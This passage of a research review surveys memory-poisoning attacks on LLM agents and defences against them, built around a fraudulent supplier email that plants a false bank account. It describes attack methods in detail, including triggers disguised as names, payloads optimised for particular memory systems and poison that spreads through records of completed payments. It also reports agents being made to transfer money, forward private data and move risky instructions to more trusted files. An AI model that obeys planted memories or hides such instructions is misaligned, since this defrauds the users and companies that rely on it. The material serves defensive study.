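The paper attributes the gap to how freely each agent writes and recalls. HERMES has a more permissive standing policy, and its memory reaches the compaction threshold after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw looks in memory only when the model calls a search tool. This explanation fits the false-fact row particularly well, since a planted fact is stored only if the agent decides to save it. It is still an inference, because the researchers compared two agents that differ in many ways rather than changing one setting at a time within a single agent.

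The paper's claim that strong-signal attacks do better on OpenClaw holds on average, but OpenClaw stored false precedents more often than explicit commands. A higher write rate also doesn't always mean more changes in behaviour. OpenClaw stored conditional commands nearly four times as often as explicit ones, yet the two changed behaviour about equally often.

MPBench simplifies how attacks arrive. For email, Slack and web tasks, the agent receives the attacker's text in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. Real agents usually fetch such text through a tool and may get no warning, so they could be easier to fool. But in every case the agent is certain to read the planted text and later receive a related question, which a real attacker cannot arrange. The tests also used only one model, and the rates may be quite different on another.

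*When Agents Remember Too Much* tests an attack, GhostWriter, that is closer to the day-3 email. The attack uses emails and calendar invitations, and the main tests use messages that state false facts or make polite requests. One message claims that a colleague has a new email address. The researchers ran 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models, after filling every memory with a simulated working week. The average write rate was about 98%, and the average use rate was about 60%. Most of these systems save something from every interaction, so the attacker did not have to get them to write. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the content before saving it, had write rates below 100%. The researchers adapted all five systems to a simulated office, so the figures are better evidence about the memory designs than about any product on sale.

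### Memories that lie dormant

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied attacks in which a document causes an assistant to store an invented fact about its user. The fact has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. They built 700 pairs, each combining a document with a false memory the attacker wants stored. The documents came from 15 sources, including court cases, emails, news articles and computer code. In 500 pairs the false memory was what the study calls a behaviour goal, which concerns the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances. In the other 200 it was meant to change how an agent uses its tools, for example by making it send data to an outsider.

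All the documents used the same attack text, with only the false memory changed. When the assistant controlled its own memory tool, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the behaviour goals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the goals meant to change its actions, but 64.2% of the behaviour goals.

The study also estimated how often an attack succeeded from start to finish. The estimates cover five of its six models and use a separate model to select which memories to recall. They apply to later requests on a subject related to the false memory.

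| Model | Behaviour goals: written | Behaviour goals: end to end | Action goals: written | Action goals: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 99.4% | 41.0% | 97.0% | 63.0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 99.8% | 58.0% | 91.5% | 65.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 64.2% | 52.0% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 88.6% | 73.9% | 67.0% | 60.0% |
| **Kimi K2.6** | 95.0% | 69.0% | 81.0% | 66.0% |

For GPT-5.4 and action goals, the write, recall and use rates multiply to

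$$0.810 \times 0.901 \times 0.863 \approx 0.63$$

The write rate here is 81%, compared with 97% in the main test, because the end-to-end analysis calculates write rates from its own sets of cases. Dividing one column of the table by another would give the wrong recall and use rates.

End-to-end success depended heavily on the subject of the later request. When the request was unrelated to the false memory, success was at most 1% for behaviour goals and 5% for action goals. A false account number would therefore rarely disturb the assistant's other work, so the company might not notice it before the next payment to that supplier.

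Claude's resistance to action goals came mainly from refusing to store false memories. In separate tests that placed false memories directly in the context window, Claude acted on 60% of those related to the task, compared with 79% to 89% for the other models. Among the behaviour cases in which the model stored nothing, Claude openly refused in about 42%, compared with 4% for Gemini. An open refusal alerts the user to attempted tampering that they would miss if the model silently ignored it.

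A write rate depends on both the model and the software around it. GPT-5.5's write rate fell when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, which present documents and memory tools differently.

The conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* reports that 60–89% of successful injections led to attacker-intended actions. In the full paper, that range applies to related tasks in which the false memory was already in the context window. It measures how often the agent acted on that memory and excludes attacks that failed earlier.

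Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks on the public websites of three assistants. The false memory entered in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the simulation, so the results show that such attacks can also work on real products, but not how often an arbitrary attack would work.

The simulations had to rely partly on leaked or reconstructed instructions for commercial assistants. They allowed one hostile document per session, although an attacker could send several. They also did not systematically test the effect of users reviewing, correcting or deleting their memories, and these actions could lower the real risk. The researchers developed the attack text using only behaviour goals, so it may suit those goals better, which could partly explain the lower write rates for action goals.

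### When correct entries compete with false ones

Some organisations let many users share one memory, so an attacker can be one of the users. In MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025, the attacker asks the agent questions that lead it to write a malicious record, which it later retrieves for another user. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments the attack got over 95% of the malicious records stored and achieved the attacker's aim in over 70% of cases on most datasets. However, the memory contained little else during those experiments.

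Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about patients' health records. The attacker wanted questions about one patient to return another patient's data. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to about 7% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama.

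With GPT-4o-mini, the attack mostly failed because the system did not retrieve the poisoned records. It retrieved the three entries whose wording was closest to the new question, and these were often correct entries about the patient. The poisoned records reached the context window in about 27% of cases, down from 100%. When the system retrieved ten entries instead of three, more poisoned records reached the context window, and the attack's success rate rose to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama.

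Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder in a hospital with millions of records, but they are extrapolating a long way from six entries, one pair of patients and one question. The total size of the store probably matters less than the number of correct entries on the same subject. Pulipaka and colleagues mixed their false memories with 40 to 60 unrelated ones, and a search for the five most similar entries still found the false memory in at least 90% of related requests. By this reasoning, payments to an old supplier with many correct payment records would be safer than payments to a new one, whose only account number in the store might come from the fraudulent email.

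MINJA needs less access than AgentPoison but more than eTAMP. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* contrasts it with AgentPoison, whose attacker can write directly to the stored collection and succeeded at least 80% of the time while poisoning less than 0.1% of it. In eTAMP, the attacker only has to alter a web page that the agent visits. The success rates of these attacks are not comparable, because each study counts attempts differently. InjecMEM's success rate, for example, was 76.6% when counting only cases in which the agent retrieved the false entry, but 35.6% across all attempts.

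### Attempts on real products

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were already trying to plant memories in the public's AI assistants. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens an assistant with a prompt contained in the link. Microsoft's security researchers found that some of these prompts also included instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. They counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that tools for making them were freely available. The count shows how widely companies have tried this but not how often it worked, because an assistant may refuse to store the memory.

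MPBench does not test this method, because the attacker's words arrive as part of the user's input. The visitor clicked the button but did not write the request and may not have seen it. An agent that trusts everything in its user's input would treat an advertiser's wish as the user's preference.

Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When AI Remembers Too Much* in October 2025. It is about the memory feature for agents on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building AI applications. Pulipaka and colleagues cite it as evidence that a malicious web page can corrupt an agent's memory in a realistic setting. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* also lists a February 2025 attack in which the security researcher Rehberger used delayed tool calls to alter the memory of Google's Gemini. Unit 42 and Rehberger were testing products to expose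 weaknesses, whereas the companies Microsoft identified were trying to influence customers.

### Screening text for attacks

An obvious defence is to inspect text before the agent saves it. MPBench tested four prompt-injection detectors and also ran them on harmless examples to measure false alarms.

| Detector | All attacks detected | Strong-signal attacks detected | Weak-signal attacks detected | False alarms |
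|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PIGuard** | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| **DataFilter** | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| **CommandSans** | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| **PromptArmor** | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its judge, did best but still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. Suppose the purchasing assistant receives 2,000 emails in a month, four of them fraudulent and worded like ordinary business messages. At these rates, PromptArmor would catch one or two of the four and wrongly stop about 20 genuine emails.

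Training on memory attacks gave mixed results. PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks rose from 18% to 47%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%, and it became slightly worse at detecting strong-signal attacks. Adapting PromptArmor lowered its overall detection from 68% to 62%.

Pulipaka and colleagues had much better results with detection. Classifiers that used a model's internal activity separated poisoned from clean documents very well, and the best document scanner located the planted text with a score above 0.96. But the attacks in that study all contained an instruction to save something and shared a common template, which a detector could recognise. A fraudulent email that only states a new account number has no such instruction or template.

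In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a four-stage screening system with plainly worded false statements that contained no instruction or hidden trigger. The system detected 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false statements. Although they made up only 1.2% of the stored material, they cut the agent's accuracy on LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory, from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi argues that better detectors would not solve the problem, because telling a false statement from a true one generally requires information from outside the text.

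Bayes' rule shows why. Let $x$ be the text of an email announcing a new bank account, $F$ the case in which the announcement is false, and $T$ the case in which it is true. After reading the email, the odds that it is false are

$$\frac{P(F \mid x)}{P(T \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid F)}{P(x \mid T)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(T)}$$

The first fraction on the right measures how much more often fraudsters write such a text than genuine suppliers do. It is large when the text contains careless wording or a suspicious instruction, and a filter can then help detect the fraud. A careful fraudster copies a genuine notice, so the fraction is close to 1 and the text barely changes the odds. If one in 50 such notices was false before filtering, about one in 50 of the well-written ones will be false afterwards. To block the false one, the filter would also have to block the 49 genuine ones.

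### Trust scores and consensus checks

Some defences score each candidate entry instead of looking for signs of an attack. Sunil and colleagues gave every entry a trust score from 0 to 1, based on checks of the agent's code, relevance to the question, known poisoning phrases and whether the answer matched the dataset's correct one. A working hospital could not run the last check, because it has no list of correct answers in advance.

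In one run with GPT-4o-mini as both the agent and the judge, the defence rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones. This kept out poisoned entries but left the memory empty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash in both roles, the defence accepted 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Every accepted entry had a perfect score of 1.0, while the rejected ones scored 0.4 or less.

No threshold could have separated the poisoned entries from the harmless ones in the Gemini run, because their scores were identical. Any value between 0.4 and 1.0 would have admitted the same 82 entries. The score measured the model's confidence in an entry, and a well-worded attack produced high confidence. Sunil and colleagues nevertheless recommend calibrating the threshold more carefully.

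A scoring rule can also let false facts through by concentrating on instructions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes a defence called AM-Sentry with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model scores each entry's usefulness for future tasks $u$, reliability $r$, type $t$ and origin $o$, and a fixed rule combines them:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad V = t(1-o)$$

The system saves an entry if $U$ is above 0.4 and the vulnerability score $V$ is below 0.6. Instructions have a type score of 1.0 and contact details 0.1, while an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction from such an email gives $V = 0.8$, so the system rejects it. But if the judge treats the supplier's new account number as a contact detail, $V$ is only 0.08. The system would then save the number if the judge also considers it essential, because $U$ would be 0.6 even with a reliability score of zero.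 The strictest level also checks for contradictions and for claims that nobody can verify. The paper reports that AM-Sentry greatly reduces GhostWriter's success overall.

Wei and colleagues proposed A-MemGuard in 2025. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, it retrieves several related memories, follows the line of reasoning each suggests, and treats disagreement as a sign of poisoning. It also saves detected attacks as lessons for later. Comparing memories suits an agent that remembers how it solved past problems, because there are several solutions to compare. *When Agents Remember Too Much* objects that a memory made up of facts has no lines of reasoning to compare.

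A simpler version could compare the facts themselves and detect that the supplier's old and new account numbers differ, but they would also differ if an honest supplier had changed banks. If the system always chose the number that appeared in the most entries, it would keep sending money to the old account after a genuine change, and a fraudster could get a false number chosen by sending enough emails. The agent can't tell from its stored entries which number is right, but when they disagree it can ask somebody to phone the supplier.

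## How memory designs differ under attack

After the purchasing assistant reads the fraudulent email, its memory system may save the whole session, a list of extracted facts or a graph of connections. MPBench, the benchmark in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, compared six classes of attack on two agents. *MemoryDojo*, published in November 2026, instead ran similar attacks against five memory systems and followed the planted text through each.

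### One poisoned tool result, five memory systems

The benchmark joins office tasks from AgentDojo, an older prompt-injection benchmark, into 155 runs of 3 to 60 sessions. Each session starts with a fresh context window. The tasks cover email and calendars, travel, banking and Slack. In 93 runs, all the tasks belong to one of these domains. Another 31 runs mix the domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed runs after filling the memory with old conversations.

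In the main tests, the researchers insert the attacker's text only once, in a single tool result during the first task, such as an email the agent opens. The agent then continues with ordinary work. In the banking runs, the attacker's goal is to make the agent transfer $10 to the attacker's account during later tasks. In the travel runs, the goal is to make it recommend a particular hotel.

| System | What it stores | What it returns for a new task |
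|---|---|---|
| **A-MEM** | One note per session, with tags and links | Up to five notes, including linked ones |
| **Graphiti**, the graph engine behind Zep | The session text, plus people, things and the facts connecting them | Up to ten connecting facts |
| **Letta** | A small core memory, the conversation history and an archive | All of the core memory, plus up to five results each from the history and the archive |
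| **Mem0** | Extracted facts | Up to 20 facts |
| **Memora** | Extracted facts, search cues and the original sessions | About ten facts, plus original sessions linked to them |

A language model checks whether the planted text is in memory, either word for word, reworded or in part. The write rate is the share of runs in which the text is in memory after the first task. The recall rate is the share of all later tasks for which the system returns the text, and the use rate is the share of those tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

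### Where each design stops the poison

The next table covers the 93 single-domain runs, with GPT-5.6-Luna as both the agent and the model that processes its memories. The first figure in each cell is for an unoptimised payload, and the second is for one optimised for that memory system.

| System | Write rate | Recall rate | Use rate | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
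| **A-MEM** | 98.9% → 97.9% | 89.8% → 93.4% | 23.4% → 47.1% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
| **Graphiti** | 98.4% → 100% | 33.4% → 30.6% | 23.2% → 30.4% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| **Letta** | 98.9% → 95.7% | 64.9% → 72.2% | 23.6% → 64.1% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
| **Mem0** | 60.8% → 77.4% | 56.7% → 71.7% | 13.9% → 29.3% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
| **Memora** | 97.9% → 98.9% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 23.7% → 32.1% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

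After the first session, the attacker's text can reach the agent only through memory. The share of later tasks affected is therefore the recall rate multiplied by the use rate:

$$P(\text{affected}) = P(\text{recalled}) \times P(\text{affected} \mid \text{recalled})$$

For the unoptimised payload, this gives

$$\text{A-MEM: } 0.898 \times 0.234 \approx 0.210 \qquad \text{Graphiti: } 0.334 \times 0.232 \approx 0.078$$

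The write rate does not appear in the formula because the recall rate already counts every later task, including those in runs where the system stored nothing.

When the poison was retrieved, the agent acted on it about equally often with A-MEM and Graphiti. Almost all of the difference in their failure rates comes from how often each system retrieved it. If Graphiti had retrieved the poison as often as A-MEM did, about 21% of its later tasks would have gone wrong instead of 8%.

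Graphiti keeps the full text of each session, but its search returns only the facts it has extracted. In one banking run the researchers inspected, the stored session contained the attacker's instruction word for word, yet none of the facts returned for a later task mentioned it. A-MEM and Memora give the agent much more of the original wording. A-MEM's notes can include long stretches of a session, and Memora follows links from a recalled fact back to its source session. In one case, a link from a harmless fact brought a poisoned session that the search had not selected into the context window.

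Mem0 stops poison mainly at the writing stage, because the model that extracts facts leaves some of it out. Its search offers little further protection. Dividing Mem0's recall rate by its write rate suggests that it returned stored poison for roughly 93% of later tasks. This is an estimate, since the runs differ in length.

The damage to Letta was concentrated in a few runs. The unoptimised payload affected 15% of later tasks and 17% of runs, so an affected run probably went wrong in almost every later task. Letta puts its core memory into the context window in every session, so poison there is loaded whether or not it matches the new request.

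A-MEM's recall rate is high partly because the runs are short. It saves one note per session and returns up to five per search, so for the first five tasks after the poisoned one, a search can return every note in the store. Those five make up about 58% of all tasks after the poisoned one in the single-domain runs. An assistant with months of notes would have many more to choose from.

### Payloads optimised for one memory system

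The researchers optimised a payload by giving a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, a description of the memory system and asking it to rewrite the attacker's text. They tested each version on a separate set of practice tasks, then told the model whether the system had lost the poison when writing to memory, failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it without the agent following it.

With Letta and A-MEM, optimising the poisoned text mainly made the agent follow it more often once recalled. With Mem0, the optimised text also survived extraction more often. Graphiti did not return the poisoned text more often after optimisation, so the share of later tasks affected rose by less than two percentage points.

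The optimised payloads could also be harder to notice at first. With Graphiti, the agent carried out the attacker's aim during the first task in 23% of runs with the unoptimised text, but in only 4% with the optimised text. The optimised text still changed the agent's behaviour later in 30% of runs. Someone who watched the purchasing assistant only on day 3 would miss most such attacks.

The researchers then ran the same optimised payloads with three other models. Graphiti had the fewest affected tasks with every model, from 0.3% to 9.3%. Letta's figure ranged from 5% to 46%, which makes it hard to call Letta safe or unsafe without naming the model. Mem0's write rate ranged from 71% to 94%, so the protection that extraction provides also depends heavily on the model that does it.

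In the runs that mixed domains, agents seldom acted on poison unrelated to the task. A-MEM returned poison for 66% of tasks outside the attacker's chosen domain, but the agent followed it in only 5% of those cases, compared with 27% inside the domain. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same pattern with their invented facts about users.

### Persistence and propagation

A system may recall the original poisoned entry long after writing it, which *MemoryDojo* calls persistence. It may also recall a newer entry that picked up the poison in a later session, which the benchmark calls propagation.

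The benchmark leaves recalled text out of the record it passes to the memory system, so a memory cannot spread just because the agent read it. A poisoned memory spreads when the agent acts on it or mentions it, or when the memory system rewrites an older entry. Suppose the purchasing assistant pays the 1,800-euro invoice to the fraudster's account. The session record then shows a completed payment to the supplier at that account. If the memory system saves this as a fact, the company has a second false entry, which seems to come from its own payment history.

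With unoptimised payloads, the agent recalled at least one of these newer entries in 18% to 40% of the tasks where it recalled any poison, depending on the system. With optimised payloads, the range rose to 37–63%. The agent usually recalled the original entry as well.

The researchers suggest that several poisoned entries together can make an instruction look like established practice, so the agent trusts it more. That is plausible, but an agent that obeys more often also creates more records of having obeyed, so the causation runs both ways. In either case, deleting the entry from day 3 would leave the later ones in place.

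### What a full memory changes

Most of these runs began with an empty memory, which an assistant that has been working for months would not have. In the last 31 runs, the researchers first filled each memory with about 50 harmless conversations containing some 500 messages. The table compares these runs with runs of the same mixed-domain tasks that began with an empty memory.

| System | Recall rate: empty → filled | Later tasks affected: empty → filled | Runs affected: empty → filled |
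|---|---|---|---|
| **A-MEM** | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| **Graphiti** | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| **Letta** | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| **Mem0** | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| **Memora** | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

The systems stored the poison about as often as before. Letta still stored it in 96% of runs, but its recall rate fell from 56% to 8%, and the agent never acted on it. The researchers think the older conversations affected which new material Letta promoted to its core memory and how it summarised that material. Each system went through only 124 such runs, so an attack that never succeeded in them might still succeed occasionally.

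When the poison arrived halfway through a single-domain run, the share of later tasks affected also fell in Letta, from 46% to 7%. In Mem0, it rose slightly, from 21% to 25%.

Conversations after the poisoning seem to help much less. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested an email assistant that reads one malicious message. The message is meant to make the assistant forward the user's private details later, when the user mentions a subject such as tax or health. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack still worked in 80% to 100% of cases after 100 harmless sessions, across four memory designs. Those sessions avoided the sensitive subjects, so they probably left few entries that could compete with the poison when the user raised one. A newly installed assistant may therefore be the easiest to poison, and using it for a few months won't necessarily remove the danger.

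### Writing poison that survives extraction

Mem0's lower write rate suggests that fact extraction is a useful filter. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks written specifically to get past that filter. Each attack is a false statement containing a trigger, a short phrase that makes the memory system recall the statement when the phrase appears in a later request. They gave each agent 2,000 genuine entries and compared a store of raw passages with three systems that process text before saving it, including LangMem, the memory component of the LangChain toolkit for building agents.

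The table gives the attacks' success rates against a personal assistant. AgentPoison and MINJA are the two older attacks, and the researchers adapted AgentPoison to work through conversation.

| Memory | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw passages** | 72% | 45% | 99% |
| **A-MEM** | 31% | 26% | 89% |
| **LangMem** | 2% | 3% | 83% |
| **Mem0** | 2% | 3% | 95% |

AgentPoison fails on Mem0 because its trigger is a string of words unrelated to the false statement. Mem0's extraction model may drop the string as noise, reword it or save it as a separate fact. MemPoison joins the trigger and the statement in one sentence that reads like a single fact. It also makes the trigger look like a name, since models tend to copy names exactly. Removing the joining sentence cut the attack's success rate on Mem0 from 95% to zero.

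Mem0 stored 97% to 100% of the false statements when they had no trigger. Extraction therefore removed oddly constructed text but let plain falsehoods through. The day-3 email would pass such a filter as written, and its trigger is the supplier's name, which will appear in every request to pay that supplier.

Further processing did not remove the poison either. After 40 rounds of ordinary conversation with consolidation, the attack still succeeded 92% of the time. The agent's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93% after the first ten rounds to 81% after all 40, so consolidation damaged the genuine memories more than the false one.

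The attack works only if the trigger appears in a later request. The attacker might hide it in a document that the user asks the agent to read, but this adds a step that can fail.

The model that decides what to save also matters. In HERMES, the agent's own model decides, and with Claude Opus 4.6 it stored the poison in 20% of attempts and followed it in 12%. When a separate memory system wrote the memories and Claude only used them to answer, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. The two tests also differ in other ways, but their results fit Pulipaka and colleagues' finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted poisoning mainly when writing memories. With GPT-5.4 in HERMES, the attack succeeded 71% of the time.

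### Raw and compressed storage on the same agent

None of the five systems in *MemoryDojo* is simply a raw log, and they differ in how they extract, search and present memories and in how much they return. The benchmark therefore compares complete systems and cannot show how much of A-MEM's or Memora's exposure to attack comes from keeping original text.

Das and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of storage by running one email assistant with four interchangeable memories. They optimised the malicious emails separately for each memory, first against Gemini 3.1 Pro and then against GPT-5-mini. They then sent the emails written for GPT-5-mini, unchanged, to GPT-5.

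| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro, optimised | GPT-5-mini, optimised | GPT-5, unchanged emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recent history kept in the context window** | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| **Searchable chunks of raw conversation** | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| **List that the agent maintains** | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| **Facts extracted by Mem0** | 80% | 85% | 0% |

Raw chunks and extracted facts were about equally vulnerable when the attacker could practise on the same model and memory. When the attack was written for another model and then used on GPT-5, raw chunks were far more vulnerable. A raw chunk keeps the attacker's wording whichever model the company uses, but extraction can spoil wording written for a different model. Extraction may therefore protect well against an email that a criminal sends unchanged to thousands of companies, but a criminal who sets up a copy of one company's assistant to practise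 on can probably get past it.

Compression can also make the surviving poison look more trustworthy. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, ran the same scenarios with raw and consolidated memories. In the scenarios based on AgentDojo, raw memories led to the unauthorised action every time, while memories consolidated by Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, led to it in only 8% of cases. But 99% of the consolidated memories presented the outsider's text as the user's own history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed, which the researchers call laundering. On a set of artificial scenarios, with Llama3-8B writing the memories, the attack succeeded every time both before and after consolidation.

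Keeping each experience separate rules out some attacks. *MemForm* (2026) tested a store that saves every episode and never merges them, so an attacker can't influence the result by changing the order of merging. Fabricated evidence still worked, filling 83.5% of the places in the search results.

### Poison in a raw log

A raw log stores everything, so its write rate is 100% by design, and the risk to the next payment depends on what the agent retrieves from it. Graphiti keeps the original text but rarely shows it to the agent. In Memora, by contrast, a link from a fact to its source can bring the attacker's words back along with the evidence. A manager checking an account number still needs such links, but the agent doesn't need to read the whole source every time it recalls the fact.

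An agent can refuse to obey a planted instruction and still leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model could follow it. *Bad Memory* (2026), which tested agents that keep their memory in files, found that models sometimes did this. Some agents also moved risky instructions to a more trusted location while editing their own files.

Other entries become harmful only when the agent recalls them together. In an example from a different paper also named *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), an attacker mentions in separate conversations that a company has two deployment environments, that the new one is faster, and that the new one has a certain web address. An agent that later recalls all three may send the company's software to the attacker. Each entry would probably pass a check on arrival, so the system also needs to check the combination before acting on it.

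A builder could keep the complete log and show the agent only a small selection from it, but a search that leaves out the fraudulent email may also leave out the manager's instruction to ask before paying more than 500 euros. Graphiti's low recall rate for poison does not measure how often it would have returned that instruction.

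## Choosing between raw records and compressed memories

A company that keeps a complete raw log still has to decide how much of it the agent reads. It has three main options, and advice to "keep the raw records" could mean any of them.

The agent can read the whole log at every step, which gives it the manager's rule along with forty days of other material. It can instead search the log and read a few passages, but then it sees the rule only if the search returns it. Or the company can keep the log in cheap storage as evidence, while the agent works from memories derived from it and opens the log only to check something.

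Evidence about one option is often little help in judging another. For example, a model that answers better from a whole log than from extracted facts might do just as well by searching the log instead of reading all of it.

### Raw passages and extracted items under equal conditions

Most comparisons of memory systems change the search method and the answering model along with the stored text, so they cannot show which change caused the difference in results. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) changed only the stored text. One store contained the transcript, cut into overlapping passages of 512 characters. For the other, GPT-4o-mini read the conversation 40 turns at a time and extracted items such as decisions, events and reminders, each with a short quotation from its source. For each question, the system retrieved 30 passages or items, ranked them by relevance with a second model and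 gave the best 15 to GPT-4o to answer from. GPT-4o-mini then judged each answer right or wrong.

The main test used 699 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations. GPT-4o answered 43.9% of them correctly from raw passages and 28.0% from extracted items. On 500 questions from LongMemEval, it scored 67.4% with raw passages and 45.4% with extracted items. The next table shows LoCoMo results with other parts of the test changed.

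| Version of the test | Raw passages | Extracted items |
|---|---|---|
| **Main test** | 43.9% | 28.0% |
| **No overlap between passages** | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| **Up to 60 extracted items instead of 15, to equalise the amount of text** | 43.9% | 29.2% |
| **Search by meaning only, without keywords** | 41.8% | 27.5% |
| **Extraction once per session** | 43.9% | 29.2% |
| **Claude as extractor and answering model** | 53.9% | 33.2% |

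Linking the passages in a graph made almost no difference. Another control stored the original sentences one by one, which made the entries about as short as extracted items. Based on that control, entry size appears to explain 6.6 points of the 16.3-point gap, and lost wording most of the rest. The judge probably didn't cause the gap, because it agreed with human graders on 95 of 100 sampled questions, and the gap stayed between 13 and 17 points across seven judge models from five companies.

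Extraction did much better when An planted facts that each fitted into one clear statement. Answers based on the extracted items were then exactly right 93% of the time, because each item included a quotation, compared with 14% for rolling summaries. The manager's instruction from day 1 is such a statement, so an extractor that keeps quotations would probably preserve the 500-euro limit.

Details that seem unimportant at the time are harder to preserve, because an extractor has to select what to keep before anyone asks a question. One analysis examined 58 questions that the system answered correctly from raw passages but not from extracted items. In 29% of them, no extracted item contained the necessary fact. The purchasing assistant might discard the account number on an old invoice, which somebody would need later to notice that the number had changed.

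One clear disadvantage of raw passages was that the system more often tried to answer questions that the conversations do not answer. It correctly declined only 6.5% of LoCoMo's 446 such questions with raw passages, compared with 15.0% with extracted items. Both rates are poor for an agent that should stop and ask when it has no reliable account number.

### How much the agent can read

Extraction came much closer to raw text in a test reported in *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (Sharma and Lall, 2026). The test compared raw conversation turns with facts extracted by engram v2, a memory system Sharma and Lall had built. The facts kept quotations from their sources. A small decision model called Jev selected which turns or facts GPT-4o-mini would read. Sharma and Lall published their plan and criterion for success before running the main test.

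On 778 LoCoMo questions, the model scored 77.0% with about 265 tokens of raw turns and 77.5% with about 251 tokens of extracted facts. The criterion allowed raw turns to be at most 5 points worse, and the largest plausible deficit in the statistical test was 3.0 points. One of the researchers then regraded the answers on which the two versions differed, without knowing which system had produced them. The largest plausible deficit rose to 4.7 points, still within the limit.

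The scores are higher than in *Fidelity Before Structure* partly because the test included many easier, single-fact questions, and probably also because its judge was more lenient. Engram v2 may also extract facts more carefully. The result therefore doesn't contradict the 16-point gap, but it shows that the gap depends on the extractor.

Choosing the right passages matters most when the agent can read only a few. When the model could read three of 30 candidates, having Jev choose them raised accuracy by 17.4 points over taking those most similar to the question. When it could read 20, the gain was 1.5 points. Extracted facts also did better with more room, reaching 82.4% with 1,238 tokens, while raw turns stayed near 77.6%. The search may have limited raw turns, because a version that considered 150 of them reached 81.5%. Sharma and Lall tried that version only after seeing their main results,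 so it needs a new test.

Compression is most useful when even one or two original passages will not fit. Sharma and Lall describe an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which condensed text beat raw records by up to 48 points on LongMemEval when the model could read only 32 tokens. Raw records did better once the relevant ones fitted. Space is similarly tight in a notes file that loads in every session, because the file may have to hold hundreds of facts. It has room for "Ask before paying more than 500 euros" but not for the conversation that instruction came from.

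### Whether compressed entries are easier to find

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking How to Remember* that searches found the evidence for a question more often in extracted facts than in raw dialogue. A fact can state in one sentence what a conversation spreads over several turns, with less irrelevant text for a search to match by accident. But the extracted facts had lost 14.5% more of the content needed to answer the questions.

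The same paper proposes TriMem, a memory system that searches the facts and then follows a link from each one to the dialogue it came from. It also keeps a profile of each person that combines facts from different conversations.

He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, reached the opposite conclusion about searching. They repeated each search until it had returned all the evidence for a question. Searching raw passages returned all the evidence in the first round for more questions than searching processed memories did. Processing had often split the evidence between entries, mixed it with unrelated material or reworded it. Two systems, MAGMA and LightMem, still held most of the necessary information and answered well when given the right entries.

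The disagreement probably comes from how the entries are written. A note that the supplier's bank account changed on day 3 should be easy to find, but the same information buried in a note headed "onboarding updates" would not be. Sun and colleagues analysed one representative system, and He and colleagues compared eleven.

He and colleagues also compared the accuracy of memory systems with that of a two-round search of the raw history, using three benchmarks and three answering models. The memory systems were more accurate in only nine of 99 comparisons. None of those nine was on LongMemEval, where many questions ask for specific details. Four were on MINT-Eval, whose questions often require combining many pieces of information or keeping track of competing ones. The researchers used only samples of two benchmarks. They also didn't test a top-end model, so some systems might do better with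 a stronger one.

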